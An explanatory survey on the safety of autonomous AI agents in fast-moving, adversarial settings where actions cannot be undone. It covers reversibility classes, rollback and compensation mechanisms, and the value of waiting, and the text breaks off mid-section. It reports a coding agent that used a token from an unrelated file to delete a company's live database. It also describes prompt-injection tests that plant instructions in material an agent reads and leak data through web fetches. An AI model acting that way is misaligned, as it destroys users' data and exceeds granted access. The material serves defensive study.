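# Safety of autonomous AI agents in continuous, adversarial and irreversible environments

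## What makes an environment continuous, adversarial and irreversible?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take many steps toward a goal without a person directing each one. Many agents work on files, web pages and code, which stay the same between the agent's steps, and a person can usually fix mistakes afterwards. Others work in markets or in computer networks under attack, and militaries are beginning to use similar models to analyse intelligence in a crisis. In these environments, the situation changes while the agent is working, other parties gain when the agent fails, and some mistakes can't be undone. Research on how agents behave in these environments and how people can keep them within limits draws on computer security, game theory, finance and strategic studies.

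### The agent and its operating layer

A language model is a program that only takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when other software runs it in a loop. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo et al., 2025) describes one cycle of this loop: the software gives the model an input, such as a user's request or news from the environment; the model reasons and produces an action; a tool carries out the action; and the tool's output goes back to the model as new information. The action is usually a tool call, which is a request by the model to do something outside itself, such as run a command, send a payment or edit a file.

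Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of an agent submitting receipts from a user's business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, identifies the amount and the vendor, and files the expense. If the company's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent uses that result to decide what to do next, without a script written in advance. It may ask for permission to look up the expense policy before it tries again.

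An agent's operating layer consists of the prompts, checks, limits, execution code and logs that, along with the model, stand between a user's instruction and its effect in the world. Engineers often call much of this layer a harness. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) use the term "operating layer" in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, their account of a 21-day event they ran in which 3,505 agents traded real cryptocurrency with users' money. One of their tests shows how much the layer matters. The developers moved a sentence saying that every trade costs 2.3% in fees from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first. The model, the wording and the market stayed the same, but the share of the model's reasoning records that mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%.

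Some parts of the operating layer only influence the model, while others bind it. Users in that event could set a slider for trade size, which changed the text of the prompt, but the model could in effect override it. They also had a maximum trade size, which the software enforced after the model answered. This maximum is a hard limit, meaning a restriction enforced outside the model that the model's output cannot override.

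### The properties one by one

AI textbooks have long classified environments by a few paired properties. The agent can observe everything relevant or only part of it, and it acts alone or among other agents. The outcomes of its actions are certain or involve chance. Its decisions stand alone ("episodic") or affect later ones ("sequential"). The environment stays the same while the agent deliberates ("static") or can change ("dynamic"). The environment's quantities are discrete or continuous, and its rules are known or unknown. A crossword puzzle has the easier property in nearly every pair, while driving a taxi has the harder one in most.

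A coding benchmark is a useful comparison because much of the evidence about agents comes from such tests. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent receives a reported fault in a real Python project and tries to fix it. The agent passes if the project's tests show that its change fixes the fault and breaks nothing else.

"Continuous" has two senses. In the first, an environment runs without resets. Each task in the benchmark starts from a clean copy of the project, so a mistake in one task cannot affect the next. In the cryptocurrency event, the most active agents went through more than 6,000 cycles, each starting with the portfolio left by earlier cycles. *ASIWorld* (2026) partly reproduces this continuity by releasing 14 agents simultaneously into a shared game world and letting them run for seven hours. Unlike a real market, the game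 world can still be replaced with a fresh one for the next run.

An environment can also be continuous in the sense that it changes while the agent thinks, which textbooks call "dynamic". *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye et al., 2025) contrasts this with the usual test loop, in which the program halts until the agent has finished thinking and then moves the world forward one step. In the paper's own loop, the agent gets a fixed allowance for thinking. If no action is ready when the allowance runs out, the program applies a default action and the world moves anyway. In the game of Snake, the default is to keep going in the same direction, so failing to decide in time can send the snake into a wall. How much the environment changes while the agent thinks depends on the agent's speed. A market that barely moves for a program answering in microseconds moves a lot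 for a model that reasons for a minute. Environments that change during deliberation are still uncommon in tests. Among the 138 agent environments in *System1-Arena* (2026), the world keeps moving while the model thinks in Atari, Doom, driving and drone flight, but not in web shopping, customer service or coding.

(The textbooks' own use of "continuous", for quantities that vary smoothly like the speed of a car, is a third thing. A market priced in whole cents can run without resets and move during deliberation all the same.)

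Incomplete information means that the agent cannot see some of the facts that bear on its decision. Game theory formalizes this with the information set, which *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) uses to score language models in two-player games with hidden information. An information set *I* contains all the situations that a player cannot tell apart. In poker, these are all the hands the opponent might hold, given the visible cards and bets. The player's policy σ(· | *I*) assigns a probability to each legal action, and these probabilities must be the same across the whole set because the player cannot fit its action to the opponent's actual hand. Coding tasks also involve hidden information, since an agent may not have opened the file that contains the fault, but nobody has moved that file to mislead the agent.

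An adaptive opponent is a person or program that changes its behaviour in response to what the agent does. For example, a thief may study a shipment's timetable before choosing when to steal it, while bad weather can ruin the shipment but does not respond to the schedule. Textbooks draw a similar distinction, counting another party as an agent when its behaviour is best explained as pursuing something that depends on what the first agent does. An adaptive opponent can exploit predictable behaviour, so the first agent sometimes has to act randomly to do well. Every action also shapes what the opponent can infer, as *Instrumenting Failure* points out. Benchmarks tend to leave out adaptive opponents. *ProofAgent Harness* (2026) reviews several of the best known, including SWE-bench, and observes that they do not always test whether an agent can withstand false authority, invented policies or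 attempts to extract sensitive data.

The textbook list doesn't include whether an action can be undone. An action is irreversible if no available step can restore the earlier situation with an acceptable amount of money or effort. Many actions that look permanent can be undone with enough of either, so engineers sort actions into several classes of reversibility instead of just two. Often the best available remedy is compensation, a later action that offsets the effects of an earlier one without fully restoring the earlier state. For example, a refund returns a customer's money after a missed flight but doesn't get them on the plane. Irreversibility is hardly a concern in the coding benchmark, because the testers can throw the copy away. The same agent could do permanent damage with one command if it had access to a company's live database and there was no backup. Irreversibility therefore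 depends much more on the setting and the agent's permissions than on the type of task.

### How the properties compound

Each of these properties is manageable on its own. Chess programs beat adaptive opponents and poker programs cope with hidden cards, but both games wait for the player to move and can be started again. A thermostat runs continuously in a changing house, but its worst error is usually to leave the house cold for an evening. The difficulty comes from combining the properties, and it is easiest to see in how the combination affects checking.

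Hidden information makes it more useful for an agent or its supervisor to check something before acting, because a first impression is more likely to be wrong. Speed makes checking riskier, because the situation changes during the check and the answer may be out of date when it arrives. One of the failures that Barton and colleagues found while developing their system illustrates both problems. The price of a token crashed in an event for which its holders were due compensation. The agents could see the crash but did not understand the payout, and they issued 4,938 sell orders in three hours. The fix was to explain the payout in the prompt, ahead of the crash, but someone had to work out that explanation first, and three hours is a short time in which to do so.

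An opponent can choose when a safety check fails. A filter that stops 99 out of 100 bad actions may be adequate if those actions arrive at random, but an opponent who finds the one that gets through can send it every time, and the filter will never stop it. The filter's average success rate therefore doesn't measure how well it protects against an opponent.

Finally, in an irreversible environment, an agent can't undo a mistake and try again. A failed benchmark task only lowers the score, and it teaches the developers something. But if an agent makes 6,000 decisions, about as many as the busiest traders above, and each has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of a ruinous and permanent mistake, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9999⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 45%. A test of 500 such decisions would show no ruinous mistakes about 95% of the time. These figures are invented, and the assumption of independence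 is generous because an adaptive opponent would try to repeat whatever had worked.

### Three settings

**A trading agent.** The survey *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an autonomous financial agent as one that holds assets or payment credentials, plans and executes transactions itself, needs no human approval for each, and deals with outside systems, including other agents. The agents in the cryptocurrency event fit this definition. Each was polled 12 to 15 times an hour and had to buy, sell or observe each time, while the market kept moving between polls. Prices reflected only the trades other agents had already made. Some of the conflict was ordinary competition, as thousands of agents traded the same 12 tokens and moved prices against one another, but *SoK* also lists deliberate attacks, such as groups of agents manipulating a price together. Settlement on a blockchain is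 permanent, so an agent can only compensate for a sale by buying the token back. At a cost of 2.3% per trade, selling and rebuying loses about 4.5% of the stake even if the market has not moved.

**An agent defending a network.** The agent reads logs and alerts and can block traffic, cancel passwords or cut machines off. An automated attack can spread from machine to machine in minutes. The intruder is hidden, often because it uses stolen credentials that make its activity look like an employee's ordinary work. It may also be watching the defence. If it sees the agent cut off a machine, it learns that it has been found there, and a competent attacker then changes methods or hurries. An attacker can also write text that ends up in the logs, so what the agent reads may be hostile. The theft of data cannot be undone. Some of the agent's actions are also permanent. For example, wiping an infected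 machine can destroy the only evidence of how the intruder got in.

**A model in a military crisis.** *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how officials must judge nuclear threats under heavy time pressure and with limited intelligence, using early warning systems in which technical faults have caused several false alarms. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a related complaint about conventional targeting, made at a hearing in Washington. In a crisis, each side's intentions are the main thing hidden from the other. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) simulates this with language models leading two rival nuclear powers. Both sides move at the same time, and each announces an intention and separately chooses an action, which may differ from what it announced. Occasionally the program replaces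 a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knows it was an accident. The simulation captures the hidden and contested parts of a crisis well. It does not capture the speed, because the simulation pauses while the models write. Nor does it capture the permanence, because the researcher can start another game, whereas a real strike is final and even a public threat is hard to take back.

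For now, models are more likely to advise on nuclear matters than to command. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. It adds that models may still shape the assessments and options that reach those humans. Bad advice is reversible until somebody acts on it, but that is less reassuring when the person has little time to think.

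### Capability, disposition and system reliability

A test of an agent in any of these settings may measure three things, and a good score on one is only weak evidence of a good score on the others.

Capability is what the agent can do, such as find an intruder or construct a valid trade. Coding benchmarks measure this, mostly by checking the result.

An agent's disposition to act within bounds is what it tends to do when it could act outside its instructions or limits. The result of a task alone may not reveal this. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) notes that an agent can complete a task through harmful actions or by violating constraints, and argues that tests should assess behaviour throughout the run as well as the outcome. Disposition is also harder to attribute to a model than capability. Jensen and colleagues count a pattern in a model's answers as a tendency only if it persists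 through changes that shouldn't matter, such as asking again or reordering the options. They asked eight models each question five times. On questions about escalation, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases, and at least four agreed in 67%. The models therefore often favoured one answer, but anyone who ran the test only once would have mistaken a fair amount of random variation for a stable tendency.

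System reliability is how consistently the model and its operating layer together do what they should in actual use. Consistency is a stricter standard than average success. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. The operating layer can raise reliability without changing the model's capability or disposition. In an internal test by Barton and colleagues, better models raised the share of correctly constructed transactions from 87% to 96%, and checks outside the model raised it to 99.9%. In the live event, 99.9% of the transactions that passed the checks and were sent for settlement did settle. These figures are good evidence that the system processes transactions reliably, but they don't measure judgement, since a valid trade that settled would count as a success even if it lost its owner most of the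 stake.

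## How can one tell in advance whether an action can be undone?

A valid request with the right credentials can still do enormous damage. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in the staging environment, a separate area for trying out changes, when a credential didn't match. The agent looked for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion took nine seconds and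 required no confirmation, and the backups disappeared with it.

The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people came to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible.

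Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane announced the recovery of the data on Sunday, and that Railway's chief executive said it took 30 minutes once the two had connected. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company keeps copies at another site in case of disaster. The ordinary backups had only looked unavailable in the interface. Crane complained that every Railway token gave full access, but Abdelwahab writes that narrower ones existed, though the setup process didn't make it obvious which to choose.

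Abdelwahab's account also suggests that whether an action can be undone can depend on the interface used to perform it. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to cancel the deletion, while deleting the same volume through the API, the interface for software, took effect immediately. A week after the incident, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the same 48-hour delay for the API.

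When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later account of its behaviour is weak evidence of what caused that behaviour. The agent also quoted a rule against destructive commands, but the rule named only commands for git, a program that tracks versions of code. Deleting a volume isn't a git command, so a model would have had to apply the rule by its purpose rather than its wording.

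The opposite happened in Swedish television that October, when a deleted season could not be restored from backup. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) relayed a newspaper report, from unnamed sources, that an AI agent had deleted a fully edited season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. Five days later, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that an investigation by the broadcaster TV4 had found human error and no AI involvement, and that a backup had failed. TV4 is hardly neutral, but its finding is on the record and the earlier claim is not. The raw footage survived, so editors are cutting the season again for 2027. The case is not evidence about agents, but it is a good example of failed recovery. As with PocketOS, whose data looked lost for good until a copy turned up, people learned whether the deletion was reversible by trying to reverse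 it.

### The agent's state and the world's state

Restoring an agent's own memory is much easier than undoing its changes to the outside world. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) describes an agent's situation at time *t* as a pair (*E*ₜ, *W*ₜ). The epistemic state *E* is the agent's context, beliefs and accumulated information. Because *E* is only data, the software can always restore an earlier version by deleting everything added since. The world state *W* consists of the changes the agent has made outside itself, and only some of these can be undone.

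Rolling back *E* alone can cause new problems. Suppose an agent pays an invoice and the software then restores the agent to a point before the payment. The agent now has no record of having paid and may pay again. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) mentions a system called ACRFence that addresses this by recording irreversible effects and using the record to limit what the agent may retry after its memory is rolled back.

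Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes by their effect on *W*:

- **Idempotent (I).** The action doesn't change *W*, as when the agent reads a file.
- **Reversible (R).** There is an inverse action *a*⁻¹ such that exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id. In words, doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves the world exactly as it was. Creating a file and then deleting it is the usual example.
- **Compensable (K).** No exact inverse exists, but some further action leaves the world in an acceptable state. An agent can cancel a ticket for a fee.
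- **Irreversible (X).** No compensation exists, or its cost is prohibitive. Examples are a settled payment and the deletion of data with no other copy.

(The first label is slightly misleading. In ordinary computing usage, an action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Deleting a file fits that description, and it certainly changes the world.)

An action's class determines what happens if the user changes their mind halfway through a task. If the new instructions conflict with a class R action, the agent performs the inverse at a small cost. If they conflict with a class K action, there is always some cost, and if they conflict with a class X action, the agent can't fully satisfy them. Zhai and colleagues prove this in a few lines, almost directly from the definitions. Better tools can reduce these costs, but a better model or planner can't once the agent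 has acted. Railway's 48-hour delay, for example, moved volume deletion through the API from close to class X into class R without changing any model.

The paper also proposes a single number for a whole task *T*, the reversibility ratio:

ρ(*T*) = (number of available tools in class I or R) ÷ (number of all available tools)

A travel agent with 12 tools, of which nine only read or make exactly reversible changes, has ρ = 0.75. The ratio's main attraction is that anyone can calculate it before the agent starts. But it doesn't measure how often the agent uses each tool or how serious the consequences are, so an agent with 19 harmless tools and one tool that wipes databases scores 0.95. The paper infers that a run of *n* actions will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ) · *n* that cause some unavoidable loss. This holds only if the agent uses its irreversible and compensable tools at least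 in proportion to their number.

Zhai and colleagues use the classes in a recovery procedure. When new instructions arrive, the software finds the earliest K or X action that conflicts with them, returns to the point just before it, undoes or compensates for everything after that point, and plans again from there. In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, the procedure's results were statistically indistinguishable from those of starting over, and it wasted 14.6 times fewer completed steps. But the tools were simulated and already labeled with their classes, so the experiment didn't test whether anyone can assign the classes correctly.

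### A five-level scale

Waghmare and Sufi address how to assign classes to real tools, using a scale from R0 to R4. Each class applies to a call that succeeds as requested, in a stated environment and for a stated principal, meaning the person or program whose access rights are being considered.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing | Act |
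| R1, restorable | Writing the exact earlier state back | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action with a bounded cost and an acceptable result | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unbounded effort | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery or compensation is possible | Never act autonomously |

Exact restoration (R1) has three requirements. The principal must have access to a full record of the earlier state. The principal must also already have the right to write that state back without anyone else's help. Finally, no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log may meet only the first requirement.

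By these criteria, the PocketOS deletion was R3, because a full copy existed but Crane couldn't access it without Railway's staff. Somebody rating the call beforehand without knowing about the off-site copies would have chosen R4, and most people rating the same deletion on the website would have chosen R1. The class therefore depends on the action, the route, who is asking, and facts about storage that the person asking may not know.

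The third requirement explains why nobody can undo a disclosure. An agent can delete a message it has posted, but it can't make readers forget it, and no backup can restore the earlier state of their minds. The scale therefore puts any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, and a company that adjusts the classes for its own systems may not move such deliveries to a lower class. Side effects are harder to classify. If a change to a shared calendar also sends a notification, the current rules rate only the calendar change, and Waghmare and Sufi concede that a reviewer could reasonably disagree. This matters when there is an opponent, because reconnecting a machine to a network doesn't erase what an intruder learned from its disconnection.

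Any call that the software doesn't recognize gets R4. A rule can lower the class only if it identifies a specific safe form of the call, and the absence of alarming words is not enough. For example, database queries that begin with SELECT normally just read data, but they can call functions that change it. The default makes sense because somebody can check a harmless call rated R4 in a moment, while a destructive call rated R0 may destroy a database. An attacker also gains nothing by steering the agent to an obscure tool that nobody has rated.

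### How good are the labels?

The project's registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. It puts 333 tools (62%) in R0, 31 (6%) in R1, 18 (3%) in R2, 39 (7%) in R3 and 115 (21%) in R4. R0 and R1 correspond roughly to classes I and R, so the registry would have a reversibility ratio of about 0.68. The ratio is this high mainly because the R0 tools change nothing. Of the other 203 tools, 57% are in R4. Few tools are in the middle of the scale, where an agent could act and repair the effects if necessary.

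These are draft labels, written with AI assistance, and the only review so far gives little reason to trust them individually. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148. The ratings matched the registry in 75 cases, were higher in 67 and lower in six. Sufi is a co-author and approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them, so the review wasn't independent. The sample also deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool, which makes it harder than the registry as a whole. Still, the registry had 31 of the sampled tools in R1, and Sufi placed only two there. R1 is the class that would let an agent change things without asking, and much of the disagreement was over its requirements about whether outsiders might see the change and who could carry out the recovery.

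The protocol also lets a tool's maker label it as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their own classes and compared them with the registry for 481 tools, finding differences for 118. In 61 cases the difference would have changed whether the agent needed approval, and in 20 of those the maker's label would have let through a call for which the registry required it. Neither set of labels is a verified standard, so the comparison measures how much the choice of labels matters but can't show how often the makers are wrong.

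The researchers also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and counted the calls that different rules would have paused for approval. Some runs came from a customer service simulation, and others from a security test that plants malicious instructions in the material the agent reads. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could tie 29 of those successes to a particular action. Their rule would have paused all 29 of those actions, while a simple read/write rule, which pauses every change but no reads, would have paused 18.

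All 11 extra cases come from one modelling decision. When an agent fetches a web page, it sends the address to whoever runs the site, and an attacker can trick the agent into putting private data in that address. The new rule therefore treats a fetch as a possible disclosure if the agent has already read data in that session and the site isn't on an approved list. When the researchers counted fetches as ordinary reads instead, the score fell back to 18. The replay is good evidence for monitoring what data leaves through apparently harmless reads, but much weaker evidence for the five-level scale, which added nothing else to the score.

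The scale also did not reduce the number of approval requests. Across 1,209 runs with no attack, the new rule would have triggered 1,904 requests and the read/write rule 1,895. This is probably because the tested software requests approval for R2, R3 and R4 alike, so it can skip a request only for the few changes that qualify as R1. Saving a copy of a file before the agent adds to it can move the change into R1, but this removed only one request in the attack-free runs. The result is disappointing because approval requests burden the people who answer them, and the scale was meant to show where an agent could safely act alone.

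### When undoing destroys something else

Even a correct undo procedure can do harm if other people have kept working. Waghmare and Sufi applied an agent's edit to a text file, made a second edit on behalf of a colleague, and then tried to remove the first. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased the colleague's work in all eight cases. A procedure that restored the file only if nobody had changed it since preserved the colleague's work but also left the agent's mistake in place. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy with both later versions, removed the mistake and kept the colleague's paragraph when the edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits changed the same line, the merge made no change and left the decision to a person.

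The same thing happened in a database. The agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and deleting the table restored the database's exact earlier state but destroyed the new row. A test that only compared the database before the table was created with the database after it was deleted would have counted this as a perfect recovery. In an environment that never stops, such as a market or a busy company's servers, other work nearly always follows a mistake, so the chance of a clean restoration shrinks the longer the mistake goes unnoticed.

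Other standard undo commands also had exceptions. The registry rated saving a version in git as R1 because a well-known command reverses it. In the middle of a merge, however, that command restored the files but lost the markers git uses to record that a merge is under way. Reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a simple text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari, and unsaved text in a rich text editor was lost in all three. These were small tests on artificial files, chosen to probe particular claims, so they don't measure how often undo fails in general. They do show that whether an undo command works can depend on the setup, and that someone can test it in that setup before an agent relies on it.

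### Recovery machinery

Mechanisms for returning to an earlier state are uncommon in research on agents. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys 435 works relevant to agents that keep memories, permissions and commitments from one task to the next, and calls rollback the rarest capability. It finds that the research focuses more on how agents accumulate and retrieve such information than on how to govern it, recover it or give it up.

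The simplest method is to save the earlier state before acting. *Parallax* (2026) makes this a design principle for destructive actions, modeled on database logs, but acknowledges that saving state offers no guarantee for sent emails or calls to other companies' systems. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, the software must confirm that the copy exists before the call goes ahead. If the copy fails, the call returns to its original, higher class. This check could catch a backup system that had stopped working unnoticed.

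Where exact restoration is impossible, the software can fall back on compensation. The standard method is the saga pattern, which the database researchers Garcia-Molina and Salem published in 1987. A saga divides a long job into steps *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ and gives each step a compensating action *C*₁, *C*₂, …, *C*ₙ. If *T*₄ fails, the system runs *C*₃, then *C*₂, then *C*₁. It works backwards because later steps often depend on earlier ones. Say an agent opens an account with a supplier, places an order through it and schedules a payment for the order. If it closes the account first, it may have no way left to cancel the order. (The published listing of the procedure in *Revisable by Design* compensates from the oldest step to the newest, which is safe only when the steps are independent.)

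SagaLLM applies this pattern to language models. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes the system as writing the compensating actions while it constructs the workflow and running them in reverse order if a step fails, so the agent doesn't have to improvise a remedy during a failure. But a language model writes the compensating actions, so they may be wrong, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a compensating action can itself fail. For example, a refund fails if the customer has closed the account. In a market, compensating for a trade means making another at a new price, after everyone else has had time to react to the first.

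STRATUS, a system whose agents repair faults in cloud services, limits how much can go wrong before the results are checked. Kang and colleagues describe how it divides a repair into bounded transactions and saves a checkpoint for each. A separate undo agent keeps a stack of the actions taken, a list from which the newest item is always removed first. The system then uses a single measure of the fault's severity to decide whether to keep the changes or have the undo agent reverse them. Kang and colleagues call the aim "transactional non-regression", meaning that a repair shouldn't leave the service worse than before. The obvious weakness is that the system will keep a harmful change if the measure doesn't register that kind of damage, such as a leaked password.

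It is often better to delay an effect than to reverse it. Cordon, a system also covered in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, holds outgoing effects in an outbox and checks the whole sequence before releasing any of them. Railway similarly delays deletions by 48 hours. This works well for emails and deletions, which can usually wait, but badly for trading and network defence. The price may have changed by the time an order is released ten minutes late, and an intruder can continue an attack while the agent's response is held.

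These mechanisms can give users too much confidence if they are presented as a general undo button. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes an interface that shows, before a rollback starts, which steps it will reverse and which effects will remain. The list of remaining effects may be more useful, since people still have to deal with those themselves.

### Predicting reversibility

Long before language models, researchers in AI planning defined an action as reversible if some sequence of further actions leads back to the earlier state. The question became urgent in reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error, because a robot that explores freely may fall down a staircase, a problem known as safe exploration. In 2017, Eysenbach and colleagues trained a second behaviour alongside the main one, whose only task was to return to the start. If it was unlikely to succeed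 from some state, the program avoided that state. Krakovna and colleagues instead penalized a program for relative loss of reachability, meaning that its actions had made other states harder to reach than they would otherwise have been. Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) estimated reversibility from the order of events. If one situation regularly comes before another and never after it, the step between them probably cannot be undone.

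These methods learn from experience, and an agent can safely gain experience of irreversible actions only in a simulator. No company will let an agent practise on its live database. POLAR, the system Kang and colleagues built, therefore relies on rules written by a person. Before each action that would change something, it searches those rules for a way to undo the action.

POLAR first reconstructs the current state from the database and the agent's past calls. It then looks up each proposed action, newest first, and tries to assemble a sequence of inverse actions. Next, it scores each step in that sequence between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores *w*, the rule writer's confidence in it. An inverse with a condition, such as a deadline for free cancellation, scores *w* if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Compensation scores *w* · (1 − loss), where the loss is a number chosen beforehand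 for things like fees. Irreversible steps and external side effects score 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. Finally, POLAR blocks the action if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. For example, if *w* is 1 and the loss is 0.3, undoing a booking through a cancellation with a fee would score 0.7, so POLAR would block the booking.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, with 150 attempts for each combination of model and domain. Average task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations. The gains were largest for the weaker models on airline tasks, where four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two strongest models scored lower on those tasks with POLAR, and one of them fell from 0.46 to 0.21 on shop tasks. The scores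 measure completed tasks, not harm prevented, so they can't be used to determine whether the blocked actions were mistakes. Some were probably what the customer wanted. A search for inverses can establish that a payment can't be undone, but not whether it was a mistake.

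## When should an agent act, wait or ask for help?

An agent that refused every irreversible action couldn't do ordinary tasks such as paying a bill, so an agent needs more than irreversibility to decide whether to act. It also has to compare acting now with acting after it has checked something or asked someone. The comparison depends on what the agent could learn in the meantime and what harm the delay would do.

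### The value of waiting

Economists worked out the basic argument for waiting in the 1970s. The owner of a wild valley who leaves it alone this year can still build on it next year, but an owner who builds can't get the wilderness back. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) showed that a calculation using only today's expected costs and benefits favours building too often, because it ignores the chance that the owner will learn by next year that building would be a mistake. Even an owner who cares only about the average outcome should therefore sometimes postpone a project with a positive expected return.

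Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, turned this into a rule for a single irreversible investment. Commit now only if

cost of delay > (probability that new information will reveal a mistake) × (expected size of that mistake).

The same rule applies to an agent about to make a payment. Suppose the payment gains 10 with probability 0.98 and permanently loses 200 with probability 0.02. Acting now is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 200 = 5.8. If the agent first runs a check that catches three quarters of the bad cases and never raises a false alarm, the chance of the loss falls to 0.005. The payment is then worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.005 × 200 = 8.8, minus any value lost to the delay. Checking is therefore better only if the delay loses less than 3. If each second of delay loses 0.5, the check must take less than six seconds. Bernanke's rule gives the same limit, since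 the check reveals a mistake with probability 0.015 and 0.015 × 200 = 3.

The size of the gain doesn't affect this limit. If a good payment gained 30 instead of 10, acting now would be worth 25.4 and checking first 28.4, still a difference of 3. Bernanke makes the general point that only possible bad news matters to the decision to wait. A large expected profit is no reason by itself to skip a check, although in practice delay often loses more when the potential gain is larger.

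How long the agent should be willing to wait for a check also depends heavily on how often the check blocks good payments and how likely the bad case is. If the check blocks 10% of good payments, it reduces the expected gain by 0.98, and the longest worthwhile delay falls from six seconds to about four. If the chance of the bad case is 5% rather than 2%, acting unchecked has a negative expected value (−0.5), while checking first is worth 7 minus the cost of delay. The check is then worthwhile if it takes up to 14 seconds.

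*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) uses a two-period model to separate two economic measures of the value of waiting. The quasi-option value, from the 1970s work, is the value of learning for someone who has already decided to wait. In the payment example it is 3, however long the check takes. The measure from the later theory of real options, which treats the right to invest like a financial option, subtracts the cost of waiting. If the delay costs *d*, this measure is 3 − *d*, or zero once *d* exceeds 3. A designer who looked only at the quasi-option value would always add another check, because free information can't make a rational decision worse.

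The effect can be large. In simulations from *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986), it was optimal under reasonable assumptions to wait until a project's benefits were twice its cost. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) also found support for Henry's result in the choices of human subjects.

But waiting has this value only if the agent learns something while it waits. The OECD lists the opportunity to learn as a necessary third element, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whatever the owner did. This is roughly true for a trading agent waiting for a company's results, but an agent unsure which of two accounts its user meant could wait all day and learn nothing, so it has to ask.

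### Learning without a second chance

The payment example also assumed that the agent knew the probability of the bad case. Learning programs usually estimate such probabilities by trial and error. The theory behind these programs measures success by regret, which is how much worse the learner does than some reference policy. The standard goal is for the average regret per decision to approach zero as the number of decisions grows. A learner can meet this goal while making any number of mistakes, as long as they become rare enough. For example, 100 mistakes in 10,000 decisions is an error rate of 1%. But if each mistake has a 5% chance of causing a permanent disaster, the learner's chance of avoiding disaster in all 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

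*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) uses a choice between two unlabeled actions to illustrate the problem. One leads to high reward forever ("Heaven") and the other to low reward forever ("Hell"). Nothing the learner has seen distinguishes the two actions, so it can't work out in advance which to take. If it tries one to find out, it may be stuck in Hell, unable to use what it learned.

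The usual guarantees avoid this problem by assuming that the learner can recover from every error. Some theorists reset the learner to the start at regular intervals, and others assume that it can reach any situation from any other. A less obvious version judges the learner only against the best it could do from its current situation. A learner in Hell meets that standard whatever it does, because all its remaining actions are equally bad.

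### Asking a mentor

An agent doesn't have to try everything itself if it can get help from someone who already knows what to do. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models this person as a mentor. On each of *T* rounds, the agent sees an input *x*ₜ describing its situation, then either chooses an action *y*ₜ itself or asks what the mentor would do and does that.

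The payoff μₜ(*x*ₜ, *y*ₜ) is the probability of getting through round *t* without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore the product of the payoffs:

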